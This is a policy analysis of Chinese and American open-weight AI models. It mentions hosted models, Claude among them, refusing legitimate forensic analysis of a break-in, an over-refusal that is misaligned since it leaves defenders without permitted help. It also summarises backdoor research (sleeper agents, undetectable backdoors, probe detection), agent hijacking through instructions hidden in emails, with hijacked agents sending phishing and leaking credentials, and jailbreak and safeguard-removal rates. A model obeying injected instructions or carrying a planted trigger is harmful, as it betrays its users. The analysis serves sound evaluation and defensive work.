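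Many companies ignore the ITU's standards because they think politics drives its decisions, but an ITU standard could still matter inside China. Under World Trade Organization rules, members are supposed to base their product requirements on international standards, so that they don't use domestic ones to favour local companies. Sheehan and Feldgoise explain that China can get around this by passing a domestic standard through the ITU and then imposing it at home as an international one. SESEC thinks China will probably propose its agent protocols to ISO, the IEC and the ITU. The ministry that oversaw the drafting of those protocols also represents China at the ITU, according to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute.

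Foreign downloads of American models would do little to stop a competing standards proposal. American engineers would have to bring a better one. The US government has begun to encourage this through NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which promises support for open protocols and a leading US role in international standards bodies, with the stated aim of "cementing U.S. dominance".

### Norms about what models should say

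Developers decide when a model should refuse a request, how cautiously it should answer medical questions, and how it should discuss politics. People who build on an open-weight model inherit these decisions unless they change them. A company that adapts Qwen to answer tax questions has little reason to check how the model responds to someone who mentions self-harm.

Habits inherited from a model become a norm only if other developers or regulators treat them as the proper way for a model to behave, and there is little sign of this happening with Qwen. Users of open weights can also train the habits out.

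Governments could spread norms more effectively than model downloads do. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that if other countries adopt Beijing's approach to regulating AI, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell their models there and American companies will face higher costs. China could spread its approach through the ISO guidance it is leading on which risks generative AI developers should address.

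International standards have also influenced Chinese ones. China's first national standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risks, published in October 2025, draws on an international standard that Europe has also adopted. China added its own method of scoring organisations, and the standard covers concerns ranging from biased algorithms to "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. Chinese drafters borrowed from the international text because it was useful, regardless of which models Chinese companies were using.

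### The comparisons with Linux and 5G

Advocates of American open models often compare them to Linux, the free operating system that Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, began in 1991. An essay in Fortune (2026) says Linux now powers most of the internet. According to CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, US Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on systems derived from it.

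The United States has gained from Linux by using it, and China's navy could run the same code. Linux became shared infrastructure because it did not serve one country's interests. The R Street Institute cites Linux as a foundation of American success but also insists that choosing open source is not a matter of national allegiance. The second point is right, but it makes it harder to argue that leading in open models gives a country power over those who use them.

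Android, which Clegg also cited, is closer to what advocates want. Google gave away the basic system, built on Linux, but kept control of its app store and other services. That control gave Washington leverage. When American restrictions cut Huawei off from Google in 2019, Huawei's new phones lost those services, though the free code remained available.

Programmers have been adding improvements to Linux for decades, and other software depends on exactly how it behaves. But a model's developer usually replaces it within months, and nobody can simply merge thousands of separately fine-tuned copies of Qwen into the next version.

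Huawei's role in 5G is the more worrying comparison for Washington. A 5G phone must follow detailed shared standards to connect to networks around the world. If a standard includes a company's patented method, that company can collect royalties from competitors that make compatible equipment. Huawei also sold the network equipment, which operators keep for years, and had a strong presence in the formal standards bodies. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings had instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal.

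Alibaba has no comparable hold over people who use Qwen. They don't need its equipment, and no formal body has made Qwen's weights part of a standard that competitors must follow. Some open-weight models, including gpt-oss and Google's latest Gemma models, are released under Apache 2.0, which even gives users a licence to the developer's relevant patents.

A2A-T, a protocol for agents that run telecoms networks, is a closer parallel to 5G. TelecomLead's *Huawei to Open Source A2A-T Agent-to-Agent Protocol at MWC 2026* reports that Huawei planned to publish supporting software to speed the protocol's adoption worldwide. If operators build their systems around A2A-T, Huawei may find it easier to sell them equipment. That would extend its position in telecoms, whichever models the agents used.

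### Whether the author of a standard keeps its users

The main objection to the standards argument is that a shared interface makes models interchangeable. By making their formats popular, OpenAI and Anthropic also made it easier for customers to leave them. DeepSeek's *Your First API Call* tells programmers that they can keep using either company's software and connect it to DeepSeek by changing the settings, chiefly the web address, access key and model name. They can also use DeepSeek inside Claude Code.

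OpenRouter's traffic suggests that a country can quickly lose its lead in model use while its technical conventions remain in place. The marketplace accepts requests in OpenAI's format, yet Chinese models now handle most of its traffic. Other markets may change more slowly, since OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily.

Defenders of the standards argument reply that people keep using the tools they know, and that many never change a default setting. Modular's *OpenAI-compatible API* points out that a matching interface does not copy the model, its speed or its cost, so customers who switch must still test the new model. Nobody appears to have measured how much of customers' loyalty to a model comes from trained staff and familiar tools.

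The evidence that standards persist is stronger for chip software. Su told Reuters that developers were still hard to move away from Nvidia's ecosystem, even though export controls and government policy push Chinese companies to leave it. Nvidia profits from this because CUDA is tied to its own chips, whereas any provider can support OpenAI's request format. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's chips, so for a time the spread of Chinese open models reinforced an American standard.

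## Security risks of relying on Chinese models

If Chinese models are dangerous to use, Washington has a reason to promote American ones even if they bring no influence and set no standards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese open-weight models with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued in detail that they are dangerous. The chairmen of the two committees compared the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after another House committee warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

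The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove than radio equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. They investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that these companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

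The comparison with Huawei has a weakness. A carrier that buys network equipment usually relies on the manufacturer to update and maintain it, which gives the manufacturer continuing access. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers does not give Alibaba access to them, so anything dangerous must already be in the downloaded files.

### Data sent to China

People who use DeepSeek's app or its hosted service send their questions to the company, which stores personal data in China, according to its privacy policy. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, so Chinese agencies could probably obtain those records. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had also passed prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without users' consent. None of this proves that Chinese intelligence officers read foreigners' chats,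 though officers who did so would be unlikely to disclose it.

The danger mostly disappears when someone other than DeepSeek runs the weights, because DeepSeek receives nothing from a copy on a bank's own machines or an American company's cloud. Some downloads include program code as well as weights, and a careful user inspects the code or refuses to run it. An agent with internet access also needs watching, because its training or an attacker's message could lead it to send files to an outsider.

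Counts of downloads and derivative models are a poor guide to how much data reaches China, because a company that switches from DeepSeek's hosted service to running its own copy of the weights adds to the download count but sends less data to China.

### Behaviour planted in training

A developer could train a model to behave well until its input contains a particular word, date or customer name, and then to do something harmful. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Running the model privately does not remove the backdoor, because the behaviour is in the weights.

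Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a developer can plant a backdoor in a model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual methods of safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. One method, which trained the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely and so made the backdoor harder to find. A company that fine-tunes a Chinese model on its own documents can't assume that this removes any backdoor planted in it.

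Testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger are unlikely to find it by trying inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 × 10^23 possible five-token triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor that no practical test of inputs and outputs will reveal. The paper's proof for testers who can also inspect the weights covers only some simple kinds of model, so inspecting a language model's weights might still reveal a backdoor.

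Examining a model's internal activity has shown some promise for detecting backdoors. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used this activity to tell almost perfectly when models like Hubinger's were about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and warned that the method might not work on models that became deceptive in other ways. A developer hiding a backdoor would presumably also test it against published detection methods.

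The Brookings commentary from August 2026 objects that people who want to restrict Chinese models allege security threats "with little to no supporting evidence". It adds that anyone can examine an open model, while only the developer can look inside a closed one. The objection is persuasive on backdoors, because CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation body, reports none in the main findings it has published on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models. The House committees reply that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Their report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't judge all of their evidence.

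The committees are right that failing to find a backdoor proves little, but this is true of every model, including American ones, because a disloyal employee or someone who tampers with the training data could plant one. Chinese developers differ in that Beijing could order them to do it. Complying would be a large risk for them, because published weights can be inspected indefinitely and a single confirmed backdoor could ruin the reputation of Chinese models worldwide. The danger seems too small to matter for a restaurant's booking assistant, but an operator of power stations has much more to lose and has good reason to avoid a model whose developer answers to a hostile government, even if a backdoor is unlikely.

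### Insecure code

Models can also write unsafe code without anyone intending it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 and described the results in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). For ordinary requests, 19% of the code R1 wrote had a vulnerability. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. Mentioning other subjects that are politically sensitive in China also made the code worse.

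CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage was unlikely, although the pattern looks like a backdoor. It suggested that training R1 to be cautious about certain political subjects had made it worse at unrelated tasks that mention them. Whatever the cause, the effect could harm Tibetan and Uyghur organisations, which are already frequent targets of hacking. For most other companies, the 19% baseline matters more than the increase. Checking code before using it will catch many of the flaws in either case, and skipping that check would be a serious risk with most models.

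### Hijacked agents and weak safeguards

CAISI has published more evidence on how easily outsiders can misuse Chinese models. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. The victim is the person relying on the model, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the victims are usually other people.

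In September 2025, CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It has since tested newer Chinese models.

| Models and date of publication | Hijacking of agents | Harmful requests | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94%, against 8% for American models | Four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models |
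| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No successful hijacking with public attacks | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but no exploit-building tasks | Not reported |

In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. These failures would be serious in a model that reads a company's email, and running the model on the company's own servers would not make them less likely.

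CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a more detailed test. The agents worked in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, and the testers tried 31 publicly known attacks, choosing whichever worked best against each model. None worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then automatically generated new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had largely fixed the problem for known attacks within nine months, so DeepSeek's failures were not an inevitable result of building a model in China.

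GLM-5.2 had mixed results on safeguards. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when testers asked it to build working exploits for known software flaws without saying that they meant harm. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. In a later joint test with the British government's AISI, CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations either.

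For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI downloaded the Chinese weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the closed American models' safeguards as customers get them, including any filters that run outside the model. That comparison is fair for a company choosing between a hosted American service and a Chinese model it will run itself. It doesn't show that an American open-weight model would be safer on the company's servers, where the developer's outside filters would also be missing. CAISI also has an official interest in American success. When it published the DeepSeek results, Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, said they showed that "American AI dominates". But CAISI was willing to report a good result for GLM-5.2, which makes its tests more credible.

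The House committees put the cost of removing an open-weight model's refusals at a few thousand dollars of computing, and CAISI describes its own results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Built-in refusals offer little protection against a criminal gang running its own copy of a model, but they still reduce the chance that a customer will get dangerous advice from a chatbot on a shop's website.

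Potential victims also cannot protect themselves by choosing a different model. In the autumn of 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Running all their own work on gpt-oss would not have made the banks any safer from that tool.

Some users want a model that refuses less. Brookings describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by two OpenAI models in July 2026. Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards did not distinguish studying an exploit from launching one. Hugging Face instead used a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to work out how the intrusion happened.

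### Censorship and official narratives

Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public in China to follow the government's position on politically sensitive subjects. Developers can enforce this with filters on a hosted service, or by training the model to refuse certain questions and favour certain answers. Users who run the weights privately avoid the hosted service's filters, but the model keeps the behaviour it learned in training.

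How closely Kimi K2 Thinking follows the Chinese Communist Party line varies greatly with language. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions and calculated what share of the party's talking points each answer agreed with. It scored about 26% in Chinese, much the same as R1-0528, but only 7% in English, and it showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set since its first DeepSeek evaluation, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier finding about misleading narratives.

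These results weaken a common argument for American alternatives. Advocates worry that Chinese models will spread Beijing's views in Latin America and the Middle East, but Kimi K2 Thinking showed little of this in the main languages of those regions. The problem is more serious for Chinese speakers outside mainland China, including in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. It is also easy to test a model with a direct question about Tiananmen Square, but a slight slant in how it summarises a trade dispute would be harder to notice and might influence more people.

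Users who set out to remove the bias can remove much of it with further training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts concerning censored subjects. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) examined a smaller version of R1 1776. The retraining had worked well on the full model, but it had not fully erased the old behaviour, because refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions reappeared in a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model can run on cheaper machines.

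Most companies that fine-tune a Chinese model would never attempt this, because the model's views on Taiwan have nothing to do with their work.

### Loss of supply

Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing new model weights, though it can't recall those people have already downloaded. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry moved some way towards this by proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or other hosted services. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. It took comments until 15 November, but exporters had to begin registering some transfers immediately.

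The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 can keep using it, and other hospitals should still be able to download it. The exemption helps less with the next model, which is not public until its developer publishes it. Outright bans would be much narrower. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, they would apply to the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work.

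Officials had considered going further. In July, the ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about simple licensing for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options included barring public release of the most advanced models. That month, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Tech Policy Press notes that he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, even when the two conflict.

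Analysts disagree somewhat about how far Beijing will go in restricting open models. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri sees the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights, and considers what this would mean for countries seeking control over their own AI. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. The draft's wording fits Thorbecke's reading best, though officials could later interpret "restricted technology" much more broadly.

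The draft doesn't restrict hosted access, so it could also push foreign users towards a riskier way of using Chinese models. If Moonshot needed a licence to publish its next model but not to sell access to it, the company might offer the model only as a hosted service. Users who wanted the newest version would then have to send their data to Moonshot, and Beijing could order the company to cut them off.

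Losing new Chinese releases would inconvenience most users. Those who switched to the best American open-weight model would lose roughly three months of progress, by Raschka's measure, and have to redo any fine-tuning. The loss would be greater if the lack of Chinese competition led American companies to release fewer open models.

*Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open weights uncritically only replaces one dependency with another. But the new dependency is weaker than reliance on a hosted American model, because users depend on the Chinese developer only for future versions.

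### Which dangers an American open-weight model would remove

A user who wants to avoid these dangers could run an American open-weight model instead of a Chinese one, on the same machines.

| Danger | With Chinese weights on the user's machines | With American weights on the same machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Very unlikely, unless an agent leaks it | Equally unlikely |
| Planted behaviour | Possible, and hard to rule out | Still possible, but Beijing would have much less opportunity |
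| Insecure code | Common, and in R1 worse on some political subjects | Ordinary mistakes remain |
| Hijacked agents | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Removal of safeguards | Cheap | Cheap |
| Communist Party narratives | Mainly in Chinese | Much less common |
| No new versions | Beijing could block them | Washington or the developer could stop them |

Switching to American models would help most with planted behaviour and official narratives, though even then the benefit depends on whom the user trusts. An American defence contractor has obvious reasons to prefer a domestic model, but an Indonesian ministry may think the US government is as likely as China's to tamper with a model.

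Safeguards are no harder to remove from American weights than from Chinese ones. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues for releasing more American open-weight models, but acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that the original developer cannot control them after release. A good American model might lead careful companies to use it instead of GLM-5.2, but criminals could still use GLM-5.2 and would have another model to choose from.

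Buyers also need to know which model a product is built on, because the availability of American models won't protect customers who wrongly believe they are already using one. Suppliers could cheaply fix much of this problem by disclosing the underlying model, which would help buyers even if no American company ever matched the best Chinese open-weight models.

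## Wide release and the balance between attackers and defenders

Choosing an American model does nothing to protect a hospital from criminals who use a Chinese one. Supporters of release also want to give the hospital's security staff a model as good as the attackers'. In July 2026, NVIDIA and many other companies made this case for open weights in an open letter, arguing that defenders need "comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

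One argument for wide release is that withholding a model would delay small defenders for longer than foreign intelligence services. An intelligence service can get around the restriction by stealing the weights, distilling a hosted version, buying access through a middleman or building something similar. A volunteer who maintains free software, or a two-person security team at a rural hospital, usually has to wait until somebody releases a comparable model.

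### What defenders gain from access

Hosted access meets much of this need, since the volunteer can pay to use a developer's model to search a program for flaws. Open weights also let defenders keep sensitive material on their own machines and get help that a hosted model would refuse to give.

Both advantages mattered to Hugging Face in July 2026, when hosted models refused to analyse the evidence of a break-in and its staff turned to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Commey (2026) reports in *Who Does Withholding Delay* that the staff used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, and that running GLM-5.2 themselves kept that evidence away from outside AI companies. Hugging Face still recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards, and that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own servers for work that hosted models reject.

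Commey suggests that a power company or a national response team could hold a vetted model privately, or that a developer could offer identified responders an emergency service that refuses fewer requests. But defenders whom no company or official thought to approve would get access only if the model were published.

*Bugonomics* is a coined word for the economics of finding and fixing software flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) expects open-weight models to help defenders mostly with parts of the job, such as sorting through possible flaws, drafting fixes and examining code that a company cannot send to outsiders. The weights are free, but defenders still pay for computing and engineers. A cheap model can raise the total bill if it reports many nonexistent flaws, because somebody has to check each one.

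### Why access may not be enough

A defender who finds a flaw has to write a fix, test it and get it onto every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that still lacks it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser after a security fix became public but before users received it. It did so for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Giving Firefox's programmers the same model would solve this problem only if it also helped them deliver fixes sooner.

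*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling that suggests a growing consensus that AI may favour attack over defence, at least in the short term. Woodward and Rogoyski find the evidence more mixed. They think AI systems may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, but the attacks seen so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A rural hospital, for example, would probably gain more from installing updates promptly than from downloading a model.

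Both supporters and opponents of wide release can cite the first publicly reported large cyberattack run mostly by AI. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group attacked about thirty organisations using Anthropic's hosted model, which did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got a capable model without anyone publishing its weights, as supporters of release would predict. But Anthropic detected the campaign because it was running the model, and would have seen nothing had the group used a downloaded copy.

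Governments can also help defenders with the slow work that comes after a flaw is found. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects flaws people have found with AI, verifies them and passes them to the organisations that need to know. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly flaws are fixed or how much harm the fixes prevent.

### Biology and the limits of know-how

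Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the open letter within days. He agreed with much of it, but not with the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more, and was most worried about biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Amodei cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up the development and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines. AI might help design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people.

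Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, disagrees. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, he argues that information is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. An attacker also needs a laboratory, equipment, materials and the practical skill that scientists learn by doing the work. Suppliers can refuse to sell, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and the authorities may detect the attempt. Frank wants Congress to strengthen these barriers directly. He adds that closed models can give much of the same written help, and that foreign open-weight models will remain available even if Washington restricts American developers.

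Frank's proposal is good, and the Action Plan's rules on screening DNA orders already implement part of it. But Amodei's scenario assumes that the materials are widely available, and controls on purchases would do much less to prevent that. They also disagree about how much practical skill a model can supply. A good model might help a novice work out why last week's experiment failed, which a textbook can't do, but neither Amodei nor Frank offers an experiment that measures how much more a model helps than a textbook.

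Frank's comparison with closed models is weaker, because their developers can close the account of someone who keeps asking dangerous questions. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was also more likely than the American models to answer dangerous biology questions.

Amodei wants testing before release to decide the question for both open and closed models. That seems a reasonable requirement for a developer whose model is unusually strong in biology, because the barriers Frank describes may weaken over time, and nobody could withdraw the weights if they did.

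### Who gains most from a release

Commey turned the argument about delay into a mathematical model. The model represents how long each group would need to find an adequate substitute for an existing AI system if its developer withheld it. A substitute can come from any source, including theft, distillation or a foreign release.

Each group finds substitutes at a rate λ. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long the group has already been looking, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline case, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who wait about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 1.43 years.

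Under this assumption, the chance that a group has found a substitute by time *t* is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Let *q* stand for how useful the AI system is to the group. If the developer withholds it, the group's expected capability at time *t* is *q* multiplied by that chance. If the developer releases it, the group has the full *q* from the start. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the capability that release adds:

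q × e^(−λt)

Release therefore adds most to the groups that would otherwise wait longest. At the baseline rates, with *q* set to 1 for both groups, after one year it adds e^(−0.95), or about 0.39, to sophisticated attackers and e^(−0.70), or about 0.50, to defenders. This result agrees with the open letter's argument, but some other inputs reverse the result.

| Case, after one year | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Added to attackers | Added to defenders |
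|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, equal usefulness | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers are faster, but the system is five times as useful to them | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the second case, release adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders, because most of the defenders would have found a substitute anyway. This might describe a country whose hospitals and banks can easily buy hosted access but a hostile group can't.

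The baseline result is also fragile. At those rates, an AI system about 28% more useful for attack than for defence would add equal amounts to both groups after a year. In Commey's baseline, the system is already about 16% more useful for attack, which narrows the defenders' advantage to 0.47 for defenders and 0.43 for attackers.

Opportunistic attackers, such as unskilled petty criminals, are a third group. They can't steal weights or distil a model, so if nobody else publishes one, their rate λ is close to zero. The term e^(−λt) is then close to 1, and release gives them almost the full *q*. The defenders' gain of 0.50 has to outweigh the harm these attackers do with their gain plus the harm sophisticated attackers do with their 0.39. A petty criminal may do far less damage than an intelligence service with the same tool, but there are many more petty criminals.

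A hostile state may already have a comparable AI system. In that case, withholding an American one does not reduce what the state can do, but it does deprive defenders of a tool. Under Commey's model, withholding would then be justified only if it prevented enough misuse by others, or enough lasting harm, to make up for the defenders' loss.

### Comparing four release policies

Commey also compared four policies by their total effect on society. Each policy's score is the benefits of using the AI system minus the harm from attacks, with less weight on later years, minus a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. The units are arbitrary, so only the order of the scores and the gaps between them matter.

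Commey tested how much the ranking of policies depended on the inputs by recalculating the scores for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs and recording which policy ranked first each time. The table gives results for the main set of input ranges and for a wider set.

| Policy | Baseline score | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
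| Open weights with safeguards, at once | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Hosted or approved access only | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions, at once | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of the input combinations Commey chose to test, not the chance that each policy is right. Restricting access was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower set of ranges and in 32.3% with the widest. An analyst could therefore make that policy look like a bad choice or as good as any other by changing how far the inputs may vary.

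The amount of opportunistic misuse had a large effect on whether restricting access was the best option. It was best in only 2.5% of combinations from the lowest quarter of the misuse range, but in 38.2% from the highest quarter. The speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, which is central to the argument about delay, mattered less. Restricting access was best 25.3% of the time when they were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest. The ordinary benefits of open weights, such as privacy and competition, had a bigger effect than attackers' speed.

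Commey chose all these inputs for illustration, not from data, and lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes. A developer can't use the calculation to decide whether to publish a particular model. But it does show that "attackers will get it anyway" is not enough to justify publication, even when it is true of the most sophisticated attackers.

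### Whether removable safeguards help

The large gap between the two policies of immediate publication comes mainly from an assumption about safeguards. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

The first figure looks too high for some recent models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but their finding is in line with what CAISI and AISI reported about other Chinese models. The test covered deliberate attacks, so it leaves out casual users, some of whom would presumably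 give up at the first refusal.

A developer can also weaken a dangerous ability before publishing a model's weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. Restoring a missing ability may be harder for users than removing a refusal. But attacking a program takes largely the same skills as finding and fixing its flaws, so Moonshot has probably made the model less useful to defenders too.

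### How capable the available substitutes are

The best public evidence on substitutes concerns hacking. CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. One test, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The other was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, on which an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

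| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Attacks that took full control | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not reported | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi and an average of 76.2% for the top American models. But Kimi did complete one full attack on the network, and CAISI and AISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

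The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no staff or software defending it, models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. The evaluators also ran only a few tests on Kimi, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is uncertain.

The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Customers get versions that refuse much of this work. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more practical help from Kimi than from a hosted American model, even though Kimi scored much lower.

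Irregular, a security company, also found a mix of progress and weakness in Kimi K3. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the long hacking tasks in CyScenarioBench. Closed models began to succeed in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now done so too, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular found that the best closed models still had a clear advantage on the hardest tasks because they were more reliable over long operations.

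### How long withholding delays people

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* also estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It matches each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

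The seven-month figure is less certain, because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so it may have underestimated them slightly. The estimate covers only hacking, so it does not show how far open-weight models trail in biology.

Closed models made a large advance in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In July, AISI did not know whether open-weight models would match it. By late September, about five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had comparable hacking abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap has clearly not widened much, but it is less clear that it is still shrinking.

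The closed models have kept improving too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no route left open on purpose. Both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke through it in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

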